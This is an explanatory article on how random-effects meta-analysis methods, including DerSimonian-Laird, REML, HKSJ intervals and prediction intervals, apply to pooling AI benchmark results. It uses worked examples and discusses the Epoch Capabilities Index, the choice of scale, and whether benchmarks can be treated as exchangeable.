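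However, the modified interval can be much too wide when there are very few results. In simulations by Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, its coverage was 99.8% with three equal studies and moderate heterogeneity, so it would miss many real effects. Duan, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies*, tested newer methods whose coverage was closer to 95% in similar settings, but they say no method for a small number of studies is generally accepted.

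### A better estimate of the variance

HKSJ corrects the interval but leaves the estimate of τ² alone. DL calculates that estimate with common-effect weights, under which benchmark 1 has 55% of the total. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) uses weights that already allow for heterogeneity. It needs τ² to calculate the weights and the weights to calculate τ², so it starts with a guess and repeats the following step until the answer stops changing:

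τ² = Σw′ᵢ²[(yᵢ − mean)² − sᵢ²]/Σw′ᵢ² + 1/Σw′ᵢ

with negative values set to zero. The first term is a weighted average of how far each result lies from the mean, squared, minus its sampling variance. The second term is the correction that ordinary maximum likelihood lacks.

In the example, the REML iteration can start from DL's τ² estimate of 20.8. The first step gives 28.8, and the estimate settles at 33.2. REML therefore estimates τ at 5.8 points, compared with 4.6 under DL. The mean lead rises only slightly, from 6.3 to 6.5.

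Intervals can still be too narrow with REML. The review *Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis* describes simulations in which REML, like DL, underestimated τ² when data were sparse. For yes-or-no outcomes, its estimates were less biased than DL's but had a larger mean squared error. REML also doesn't change the multiplier used to calculate the interval. Partlett and Riley tested REML with a multiplier of 1.96 in simulations where studies were equally large and heterogeneity was ten times the sampling variance. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true mean 82% of the time with three studies, 88% with five and 92% with ten. Switching to HKSJ brought all three figures to about 95%.

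For the five benchmarks, REML gives an interval of 1.1 to 11.9 points with the 1.96 multiplier and −1.5 to 14.5 points with HKSJ. The choice of interval method matters more here than the choice between DL and REML.

### What Cochrane changed

Until 2024, RevMan, the program Cochrane's reviewers use, had DL as its only random-effects method and offered only a Wald-type interval, which is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It now uses REML by default to estimate τ², with DL as an option (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook).

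The default interval, however, is still the Wald-type one. RevMan prompts the user to switch to HKSJ when the estimated τ² is above zero and there are more than two results. Cochrane recommends the following choices:

| Estimated τ² | Number of results | Default interval | Recommended interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Three or more | Wald-type | HKSJ |
| Above zero | Two | Wald-type | Wald-type |
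| Zero | Any | Wald-type | Wald-type |

An evaluator who entered the five benchmarks and ignored the prompt would get an interval of 1.1 to 11.9 and conclude that A is better on average. The recommended interval, −1.5 to 14.5, includes zero, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

The Wald-type interval stays in the recommendations because the HKSJ interval can be too narrow when τ² is zero and is often too wide to be useful with two results, where the multiplier is 12.71. Deeks and colleagues give an example in which three studies all show a clear benefit from the treatment but differ on its size, and the HKSJ interval is so wide that it includes serious harm. They warn that relying on it could lead reviewers to dismiss an effective treatment, and suggest that the Wald-type interval might be preferable, even though it is likely to be too narrow. For two or three studies, they advise calculating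 both intervals and comparing them.

Veroniki and McKenzie (2025), in *Demonstration of New Random-Effects Methods in RevMan*, apply the old and new methods to six trials of acupuncture for period pain. DL estimates τ² at 1.43 and REML at 2.82. The old method, DL with a Wald-type interval, gives a change in symptom score between −3.33 and −1.17. Switching only the interval to HKSJ gives −4.12 to −0.37, and switching to REML as well gives −4.19 to −0.39. As with the benchmarks, almost all of the widening comes from HKSJ. Veroniki and McKenzie also warn against running several methods and reporting the most favourable result. The same rule would suit a developer comparing its own model with a rival's, since whether the lead is significant in the benchmark comparison depends on the choice of interval.

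### The same average from very different evidence

All of these intervals are for the mean lead. A random-effects interval can be narrow even when the true values are far apart, though readers often take it as the range in which most of them lie.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrate this with two sets of data. One contains eight trials of human albumin, a blood protein, for critically ill patients. The trials agree so well that the estimated τ² is zero. The other contains 80 studies, some strongly in favour of the treatment and others strongly against it, which Higgins and colleagues invented so that the random-effects mean and standard error would match those of the eight trials. Both sets give a risk ratio of 1.64 with an interval from 1.04 to 2.58, where values above 1 mean that the treatment does harm.

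A doctor should react very differently to the eight trials and the 80 studies, even though their pooled results are identical. The eight trials suggest that albumin is fairly consistently harmful, while the 80 studies suggest that it helps some groups of patients and harms others, so somebody should find out which. The pooled results are identical because the larger number of studies offsets their disagreement. The standard error can be no smaller than τ/√k, so a larger k allows a larger τ for the same standard error. With 80 benchmarks, for example, a standard error of 2.27 points is compatible with true leads that have a standard deviation τ of up to 20 points.

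### The prediction interval

To describe the spread as well as the average, Higgins and colleagues proposed a prediction interval for the true value of one new result. Two things separate that value from the pooled mean. The new value differs from the true mean, with variance τ², and the pooled mean differs from the true mean by its own error. If the two are independent, their variances add up, and the interval is

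mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the pooled mean. Higgins and colleagues use a t value with k − 2 degrees of freedom and describe this as a compromise, because the exact distribution is complicated. Deeks and colleagues now give the formula with k − 1.

For the five benchmarks, the DL estimates give a prediction standard error of √(20.8 + 5.15), or 5.09 points. With k − 2 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 3.18 and the prediction interval runs from −9.9 to 22.5 points. With k − 1, the multiplier is 2.78 and the interval runs from −7.8 to 20.4. RevMan uses 1.96 if the user has kept the Wald-type interval for the mean, and the interval then runs from −3.7 to 16.3. The choice of multiplier is fairly arbitrary, but it makes the widest of these intervals more than 50% wider than the narrowest.

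Even the narrowest of the three intervals includes benchmarks on which B is better. Under the k − 2 approximation, there is about a 15% chance that B is truly ahead on a new benchmark, assuming the evaluator has no advance reason to think it will favour either model more than the first five did. The measured lead would vary more than the true lead, because the new benchmark has its own sampling error. If its standard error were 2 points, the k − 1 interval for the measured lead would run from −8.9 to 21.5.

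With thousands of similar benchmarks and the same estimates, the confidence interval would shrink almost to a point at 6.3, but the prediction interval would shrink only to about −2.6 to 15.2 (6.3 ± 1.96 × 4.6).

### How well prediction intervals work

The formula uses a t value to allow for uncertainty in τ², but only roughly. Partlett and Riley tested the k − 2 version with REML estimates. When heterogeneity was ten times the sampling variance and the studies were equally large, coverage was close to 95% with five or more studies. When heterogeneity was only as large as the sampling variance, coverage fell from 100% with three studies to 93% with five and 88% with ten. The t multiplier is 12.71 with three studies, which makes almost any interval wide enough, but 2.31 with ten, which is too small to compensate when the estimated τ² is close to zero.

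Newer methods handle this by using many plausible values of τ² instead of one. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) describes a procedure that draws a value of τ² from a distribution reflecting its uncertainty, then a mean that fits that value, and then a new true value. Repeating this many times gives a range of predictions. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) found that a related method typically reached 95% coverage with more than three studies, while versions that ignored the uncertainty in τ² typically did not.

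In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) point out that even a method with perfect coverage doesn't guarantee that a particular published interval covers 95% of the true values, because the 95% is an average over many meta-analyses. They simulated 3,024 scenarios and recorded what share of the true values each interval covered. One method, a bootstrap that also draws many values of τ², had average coverage close to 95% even with three to five studies. But with five studies and high heterogeneity, very few of its intervals covered close to 95% of the true values. About 60% of them covered more than 99%, and a small number covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%.

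In the five-benchmark example, if the true mean lead is 6.3 points and the true leads follow a bell curve, the coverage of the prediction interval from −9.9 to 22.5 depends on τ. The interval covers more than 99.9% of the true leads if τ is 4.6 points, but only about 60% if τ is 19, at the upper end of its confidence interval. The evaluator can't tell from five results which value of τ is closer to the truth.

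A prediction interval that includes zero is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks. Mátrai and colleagues cite a re-analysis of 479 significant Cochrane meta-analyses in which 72% of the prediction intervals included "no effect". They attribute this largely to most meta-analyses having few studies, which usually makes the intervals wider than the real spread.

Experts disagree about how many studies a prediction interval needs. Deeks and colleagues encourage using one with about five or more, provided that small studies don't give systematically different results from large ones. Mátrai and colleagues advise against it below 15 studies, or below 30 if I² is under 50%. The stricter advice seems safer when readers will treat the interval as a forecast, as someone choosing between two models probably would. Few model comparisons include 15 similar benchmarks. With only five, an evaluator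 would do better to report each lead with its standard error, and to add the HKSJ interval only if readers need to know about the average.

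## Which quantity can be averaged across different benchmarks?

The five-benchmark example pooled Model A's lead over Model B. An evaluator could also put Model A's own scores into the DL formulas, but the resulting average and interval would depend mostly on the benchmarks.

### Scores and leads

DerSimonian and Laird defined a clinical trial's result as a contrast, such as the difference, between the share of patients with some event in the treatment group and the share in the control group. A hospital with sicker patients may see more deaths in both groups, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of that effect. A raw benchmark score is like the death rate in the treatment group alone, because it depends on both how good the model is and how hard the items are.

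Suppose A scores 90%, 60% and 30% on three benchmarks, B scores 85%, 55% and 25%, and every score has a standard error of 3 points.

| Quantity | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | DL mean and 95% margin | DL τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 ± 34 | 29.8 |
| B's score | 85 | 55 | 25 | 55 ± 34 | 29.8 |
| A's lead | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 ± 4.8 | 0 |

The intervals for the two models' scores overlap almost completely, even though A leads by 5 points on every benchmark. The HKSJ correction gives an absurd interval for A's average score, from about −15% to 135%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from differences in difficulty between the benchmarks.

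To see why subtraction works, write the true score of model m on benchmark b as

θ(m,b) = a(m) − d(b) + g(m,b)

where a is the model's general level, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is how much better or worse this model does on this benchmark than a and d predict. A's lead is then

θ(A,b) − θ(B,b) = a(A) − a(B) + g(A,b) − g(B,b)

Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the difficulty and anything else that moves both scores by the same amount, such as a strict marking rule. If the terms vary independently and g has the same variance for both models, τ² is Var(d) + Var(g) for raw scores and 2Var(g) for leads. Leads are therefore more consistent than raw scores whenever difficulty varies more than the models' particular strengths do. The remaining heterogeneity is also more useful, since it suggests that A is relatively better at some kinds of task than at others.

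The cancellation requires that both models be tested under the same conditions. If A's developer tested A with an in-house scaffold and someone else tested B with a standard one, A's lead includes any advantage from the scaffold. A lead also doesn't show how good either model is, since five points could separate two excellent models or two useless ones.

### Points, odds or standard deviations

A benchmark can't shift every score by the same number of points, because scores stop at 0% and 100%. If model B scores 98%, model A can't lead by 5 points. DerSimonian and Laird warned more generally in 1986 that an effect that is constant on one scale varies on another, unless the treatment has no effect. Using the wrong scale could therefore create heterogeneity that would be absent on a different scale.

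DerSimonian and Laird thought this was unlikely to matter in practice unless the control groups' rates covered a very wide range or were all close to 0 or 1. In those cases they suggested analysing the data both as differences and as odds. Their own nine sets of trials gave similar conclusions about heterogeneity on both scales. Benchmarks are much more likely to fall into one of these cases, since a model may score 30% on one and 98% on another.

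The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. The table converts a constant lead of 0.5 in log-odds to percentage points.

| B's score | A's score | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 |

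With enough items, DL would find heterogeneity in the last column and none in the log-odds. Conversely, the constant 5-point leads from the first example become unequal in log-odds, at 0.46, 0.20 and 0.25.

DerSimonian and Laird found the difference the most intuitive measure for trials because it gives the percentage of patients who benefit. Percentage points are similarly intuitive for benchmarks, since a 5-point lead means five more tasks solved per hundred. But when scores vary widely, the log-odds scale is usually safer. An evaluator can pool results on that scale and then translate the pooled result for a stated starting score, for example "enough to raise a model from 50% to 62%".

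Another option is a standardised difference, which divides the lead by a standard deviation, for instance that of many models' scores on the same benchmark. This allows the evaluator to include benchmarks that don't use percentages, such as those that count money earned. But the result depends on which models are used to calculate the standard deviation. A 5-point lead is a quarter of a standard deviation if old, weak models are included and the standard deviation is 20 points, but a full standard deviation if only recent models are included and it is 5 points. Unless the evaluator uses the same models for every benchmark, the choice of models can look like heterogeneity between benchmarks.

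### Benchmarks that are nearly solved

The scale also determines the weights. In percentage points, high scores get the largest common-effect weights. With 200 items each, a score of 98% gets about 13 times the weight of a score of 50%. The log-odds scale reverses this because the sampling variance there is 1/(np(1 − p)), which gives the 98% score about one thirteenth of the weight of the 50% score.

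Suppose models A and B take two benchmarks of 200 items each. On the easy one, A gets 197 items right and B gets 196. On the harder one, A gets 120 and B gets 100.

| Benchmark | Lead in points | Common-effect weight | Lead in log-odds | Common-effect weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (98.5% against 98%) | 0.5 | 93% | 0.29 | 6% |
| Harder (60% against 50%) | 10 | 7% | 0.41 | 94% |

In points, the common-effect average is 1.1, almost entirely because of the easy benchmark. The DL estimate of heterogeneity is above zero, which makes the weights more equal (63% and 37%) and raises the average to 4.1. In log-odds, the two results agree so well that the estimate of τ² is zero, and the average is 0.40, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 60%.

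The easy benchmark showed a small lead because it had no room for a large one. When leads are measured in points, its small standard error makes this look like precise evidence that the models are about equal. Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to the maximum, therefore pull the average lead toward zero. As more benchmarks saturate, a pooled lead in points can shrink even if one model remains just as far ahead in ability. DL reduces the problem by weighting the benchmarks more evenly, but it still treats the lead on each saturated benchmark as a draw from the distribution of leads.

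The log-odds of a perfect score are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers. A perfect score then has log-odds of 4.1 on 30 items and 6.9 on 500, so the value depends on the number of items and the choice of correction.

A benchmark can also reach its ceiling well below 100% if some of its answers are wrong. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for Tiers 1–3 of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If a model could get no credit on the faulty items, a perfect model would have scored 57%, which looks like the middle of the scale, where scores are informative. Guessing raises the floor, to 25% on questions with four options. Epoch rescales scores so that guessing gives zero and the highest possible score gives one. For example, a 40% score on four-option questions becomes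 (40 − 25)/75, or 0.2.

Rescaling fixes the limits but can't supply information that a benchmark never collected. Two models that score zero may differ greatly in ability, and so may two with perfect scores. Epoch AI points out that models improve too quickly to spend much time in the range where a benchmark can separate them.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Score differences between two models can be averaged across benchmarks only when both models were tested on the same ones. An old model and a new one may have no shared benchmark on which both score between the floor and the ceiling. The comparison then has to go through other models, which requires an estimate of how hard each benchmark is.

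Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a method similar to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score(m,b) = σ(α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a larger slope makes the score rise faster around that point. The slope depends largely on how much the questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of about the same difficulty separates models well, but only in a narrow range of capability. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty covers a wider range but has few questions at each level, as *A benchmark is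 a sensor* explains.

On the log-odds scale, the model is a straight line, α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)], so A's lead over B is α(b) × [C(A) − C(B)]. The difficulty D(b) cancels, as before, but the slope α(b) remains. Even if a single number describes each AI model perfectly, DL applied to log-odds leads will show heterogeneity when the slopes differ and the benchmarks have enough items.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores because such models do little to link the benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, and others came from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models.

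The fitting procedure chooses values that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty on large values. The predictions would stay the same if every C and D were increased by the same constant, or if every slope were multiplied by some number and every C and D divided by it. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

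The fit weights all scores equally, so a result from MMLU, a broad knowledge test with roughly 16,000 questions, counts no more than one from a few dozen tasks. It also has no separate term for heterogeneity. To get error bars, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best value until the total error rose by 5%. The bars show how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but the 5% is a chosen threshold, so they have no stated coverage and aren't 95% intervals.

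A separate check dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, so the overall trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. Predictions of individual scores are much less exact. Their mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction is off by about 10 percentage points, which is more than most leads between competing models.

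Ho and colleagues also replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Under the straight line, leads in percentage points, rather than in log-odds, are proportional to differences in capability. The line fitted the 1,324 scores as well as the S-curve did, with a mean squared error of 0.0095, so we can't tell from those scores which scale is right.

They expect the model to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the items and answers would be unchanged. Analyzing individual items would avoid this problem, but many benchmarks publish only totals.

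### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and places every other model relative to them.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Increasing ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same 10-point gap in capability therefore produces a lead of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

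Among today's best models, the order is reversed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174 and GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 169. With those values, the equation predicts that Fable 5.2 leads by about 4 points on WeirdML and by less than half a point on ARC-AGI, where both models are close to the maximum score. DL would treat these leads as two draws from one distribution, but the ECI model explains the difference between them.

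Epoch used least squares for the ECI until November 2026. Álvarez and Barry then replaced it with a method that produces a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026). Epoch publishes the mean capability for each AI model with a 90% credible interval, which contains the true capability with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The two reference models have no interval because their scores define the scale.

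The new model assumes that observed scores scatter around the predicted score μ with standard deviation

2σ(b) × √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ(b), now a number rather than the S-curve, is the benchmark's noise at a predicted score of 50%. The scatter shrinks near 0% and 100%, just as sampling error does. If σ(b) were 0.1, the centre of Epoch's starting assumption, scores would scatter as much as if each came from only 25 items. On a benchmark with 500 items, sampling error would account for about 2 of those 10 points at a score of 50%. The rest would have to come from different test conditions and from models' particular strengths and weaknesses. DL estimates this extra variation separately as τ², while the ECI combines it with sampling error in σ(b).

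The ECI does allow direct comparisons between pairs of models. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities refer to a single general capability, so the 99% doesn't mean that Astra will win on 99% of benchmarks. Before the update, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software index.

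To calculate an index for one field, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only that field's benchmarks. *Domain-specific ECI* warns that this procedure makes every field's index rise at the same overall pace. The indices can therefore show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

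Perfect scores still cause a problem, because the beta distribution that Epoch uses for the scatter can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. It does so because the formula for the beta distribution uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%. With a limit of 99.99%, the same perfect score would be stronger evidence of high capability, even though the model had answered no additional items.

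Another source of bias is that Epoch takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, to capture its best performance. The highest score is likely to be partly luck. If five settings were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the best of the five would be about 3.5 points too high on average. This bias favors models tested in many ways over those with a single result.

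### Is there one ability to measure?

A single capability score makes sense only if the same models tend to do well on different benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

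Much of this agreement could come from comparing old models with new ones. Height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged six to sixteen because both increase with age. Epoch's data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering only recent models might disagree more. For choosing between current models, the relevant correlation is the one among models of the same generation.

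Some of the correlations also rest on very few models, since Epoch required each pair of benchmarks to share only five. With five models, only identical rankings would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Epoch's median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks adds little evidence, because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. One component captured about half of the variation, with similar positive weights on the main benchmarks. A much smaller component, only borderline significant, separated out models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Ho and colleagues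 saw a similar pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models recognize places in images.

Epoch had to fill in missing scores using the most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Other analyses have produced different results. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three underlying factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) in 2023, while Ilić found only one that year.

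Even a strong common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Existing benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but on a task that developers had not worked on, a high ECI would predict a good result only in the deep case. Epoch suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that is absent from the training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contains, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for the models.

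## What population do deliberately different benchmarks represent?

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a single ability underlies a model's scores. DL does not require that assumption, but it does assume that the tested benchmarks represent a wider set, and it is hard to say which other benchmarks belong to that set.

### Sampling from a population of studies

DerSimonian and Laird regarded their trials as a sample from "a population of possible treatment evaluations", and the first of their model's two stages draws a study from that population. The population is fictional even for clinical trials, but assuming it exists is fairly harmless there. If researchers have run 26 trials of antibiotics in colon surgery, it is easy to imagine a 27th, and all 26 presumably addressed much the same question.

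Benchmark makers often try to make their tests different from existing ones, either by measuring a skill that those tests miss or by replacing a test that the best models have solved. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the Intelligence Index, replaced two of the Index's evaluations with harder versions that it said "better separate frontier models" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

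Removing problems that all the tested models solve widens the leads between them. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, of which the Index uses 40. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven frontier models solved the other 30 in all five attempts. The seven models had identical scores on those 30 problems in those runs, so dropping them multiplies every lead among the seven by 70/40. A 4-point lead, for example, becomes a 7-point lead. If evaluators removed the same proportion of such problems from every benchmark in a comparison, τ would also rise by 75%.

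The mix of subjects has a similar effect. Suppose Model A leads Model B by exactly 10 points on every programming benchmark and ties with it on every science benchmark.

| Share of programming benchmarks | Mean lead | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

The two models are the same in every row, and only the evaluator's choice of benchmarks varies. Both the mean and τ depend on that choice. A large τ could mean that A is an uneven model, or that the evaluator was careful to cover many subjects.

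DerSimonian and Laird saw some of this coming. Their 1986 paper warns that reviewers may be combining "incommensurable studies" to answer one question.

### Manski's objection

The economist Charles Manski thinks the idea of a population of studies is too vague to be useful even in medicine. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) accepts meta-analysis in its original setting, where several studies draw random samples from the same group of patients and the raw data are unavailable. A weighted average is then the best substitute for merging the samples. But researchers rarely have several studies of the same population, and Manski objects to how they use meta-analysis when they don't.

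Manski objects that DerSimonian and Laird never explained what the population of possible studies is, why the studies at hand should be a random sample from it, or why a doctor should care about its mean. A doctor needs to know the average outcome among patients, which is different from an average over possible studies. His example is a meta-analysis of ten studies of cancer risk in women with BRCA mutations, which called its weighted average a "consensus estimate" although the studies covered different populations and reported different risks.

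The second part seems to me the harder one to answer for AI. A buyer, who takes the doctor's place here, wants to know which model will do better on their own tasks, but an average over possible benchmarks is an average over whatever people find worth benchmarking.

Manski proposes asking what each study would imply about the population of interest if its sample were infinitely large. The answer is usually a range, and the combined answer is the overlap of the ranges. If three studies put a survival probability at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1, the overlap is 0.5 to 0.6.

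We can try this on the five benchmarks from the worked example, where A's leads were 4, 10, −2, 7 and 16 points. Suppose a buyer assumes that A's lead on the buyer's tasks is within 15 points of its lead on each benchmark. Ignoring sampling error, A's lead on those tasks must then be between 1 and 13 points. If the buyer assumes 10 points instead, the range shrinks to between 6 and 8. An assumption of 8 points must be wrong, because no lead is within 8 points of all five results. Greater disagreement between benchmarks narrows this range but widens a DL interval. For a given assumption, the range also depends only on the two most extreme results, one of which has a standard error of 4 points. The proposal requires the buyer to state how benchmark results relate to real work, which DL does not, but few buyers could defend a particular number.

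### Exchangeability

Writing about the sampling problem in 2009, Higgins and colleagues agreed that the infinite population doesn't exist. They also called it a misinterpretation to think that the studies themselves are sampled, because researchers design each new study in light of earlier ones. Benchmark makers also design new benchmarks in light of earlier ones.

On their account, the model needs only exchangeability, which is the judgement that the true values may differ but that we have no prior information about which are larger. Formally, the joint probability distribution of θ₁, …, θₖ before anyone sees the results must stay the same however we reorder the labels. Under broad conditions, this implies that we can treat the true values as independent draws from one unknown distribution, even if nobody actually sampled them. The shape of that distribution, such as a bell curve, is a further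 judgement.

An evaluator can check whether benchmark results are exchangeable by imagining swapping the names of two benchmarks before the results arrive. If the swap would change the evaluator's predictions, the results are not exchangeable.

Raw scores fail badly, since anyone would expect a lower score on a harder benchmark. Leads do better, but even they fail in many ordinary cases:

- If both models are likely to score about 98% on an old benchmark, the lead there will be small in percentage points.
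- If a benchmark's questions were public before A's training and after B's, A may have seen the answers.
- If one of the models is a Claude model, Epoch AI's analysis suggests that it will do relatively well on agentic tasks and relatively badly on mathematics.

Such expectations can be wrong. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 10 points on AutomationBench, an agentic test. But exchangeability depends on what the evaluator could reasonably expect before seeing the results, so a surprising result doesn't restore it.

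This reply answers the objection that nobody sampled the studies. It is a weaker answer to Manski's example of the doctor, because the mean can be coherent under exchangeability without being a quantity anybody needs. Exchangeability also requires the evaluator to know little about the benchmarks or to ignore what is known, and people who compare AI models professionally know a lot about them.

### Using what is known

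Higgins and colleagues suggest a way out. If an important characteristic separates the studies, the analyst can include it in the model and judge only the remaining differences to be exchangeable. This is called meta-regression, and its simplest form is

θᵢ = μ + βxᵢ + δᵢ

where xᵢ describes the benchmark, β is the effect of that characteristic on the lead, and δᵢ is what remains. The variance of δᵢ takes the place of τ². If xᵢ is 1 for programming and 0 for science, μ is the mean lead on science and μ + β the mean lead on programming, so the regression amounts to sorting the benchmarks into two groups.

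Suppose benchmarks 1 and 3 in the example test science, and 2, 4 and 5 test programming. Measuring each lead from its own group's weighted mean reduces Q from 28.0 to 11.5, but sampling error alone would produce only about 3. The same method of moments then gives a τ of 3.4 points instead of 4.6. A's mean lead is 1.3 points on science and 10.1 on programming, and these two figures are more useful to most readers than the overall mean of 6.3.

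Five benchmarks are too few to establish that the groups really differ. The difference between them is 8.8 points with a standard error of 3.6. With three degrees of freedom the multiplier is 3.18, so the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 20.3 points and includes zero. The split also fits the results suspiciously well. There are 15 ways to divide five benchmarks into two groups, and an evaluator who tries several of them after seeing the leads will probably find one that seems to explain the disagreement.

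It also isn't always clear which characteristic to group benchmarks by. The Intelligence Index puts Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that models carry out in a command line, in its science category with CritPt. It puts Terminal-Bench 4.0 under coding. Yet the two use the same scaffold and the same pass-or-fail marking, so by format they belong together. An evaluator with nine benchmarks could group them by subject or by format, but probably has too few to group them by both.

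How much of this matters depends on what the evaluator is pooling, and DL suits some sets of results much better than others.

### One benchmark, several labs

DL suits AI evaluation best when several labs have run the same benchmark on the same model. The labs are all trying to measure the same quantity, and an outsider may have no idea whose score will be higher.

Measurement scientists have pooled results from different laboratories this way for years. National measurement institutes use key comparisons to test how well their standards agree (Possolo, Koepke and colleagues, 2021, *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*). NIST provides a free web tool for combining such results. The *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) generally recommends DL for comparisons between laboratories, though it describes the method as most appropriate with ten or more results.

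In their main example, six national institutes measured the concentration of PCB 28, an industrial pollutant, in the same sediment. The table gives each institute's result in nanograms per gram and its weight under each of the two models.

| Institute | Result | Standard error | Common-effect weight | DL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMM (Belgium) | 34.30 | 1.03 | 3% | 14% |
| KRISS (South Korea) | 32.90 | 0.69 | 7% | 16% |
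| NARL (Australia) | 34.53 | 0.83 | 5% | 15% |
| NIST (United States) | 32.42 | 0.29 | 40% | 18% |
| NMIJ (Japan) | 31.90 | 0.40 | 21% | 18% |
| NRC (Canada) | 35.80 | 0.38 | 23% | 18% |

The spread of the results is almost three times the typical standard error. A common-effect average is 33.3, with an interval from 32.9 to 33.7 that contains none of the six measurements. DL estimates τ at 1.7 and the mean at 33.6. The Consensus Builder's version, which uses simulation to allow for the small number of laboratories, gives an interval from 32.0 to 35.2.

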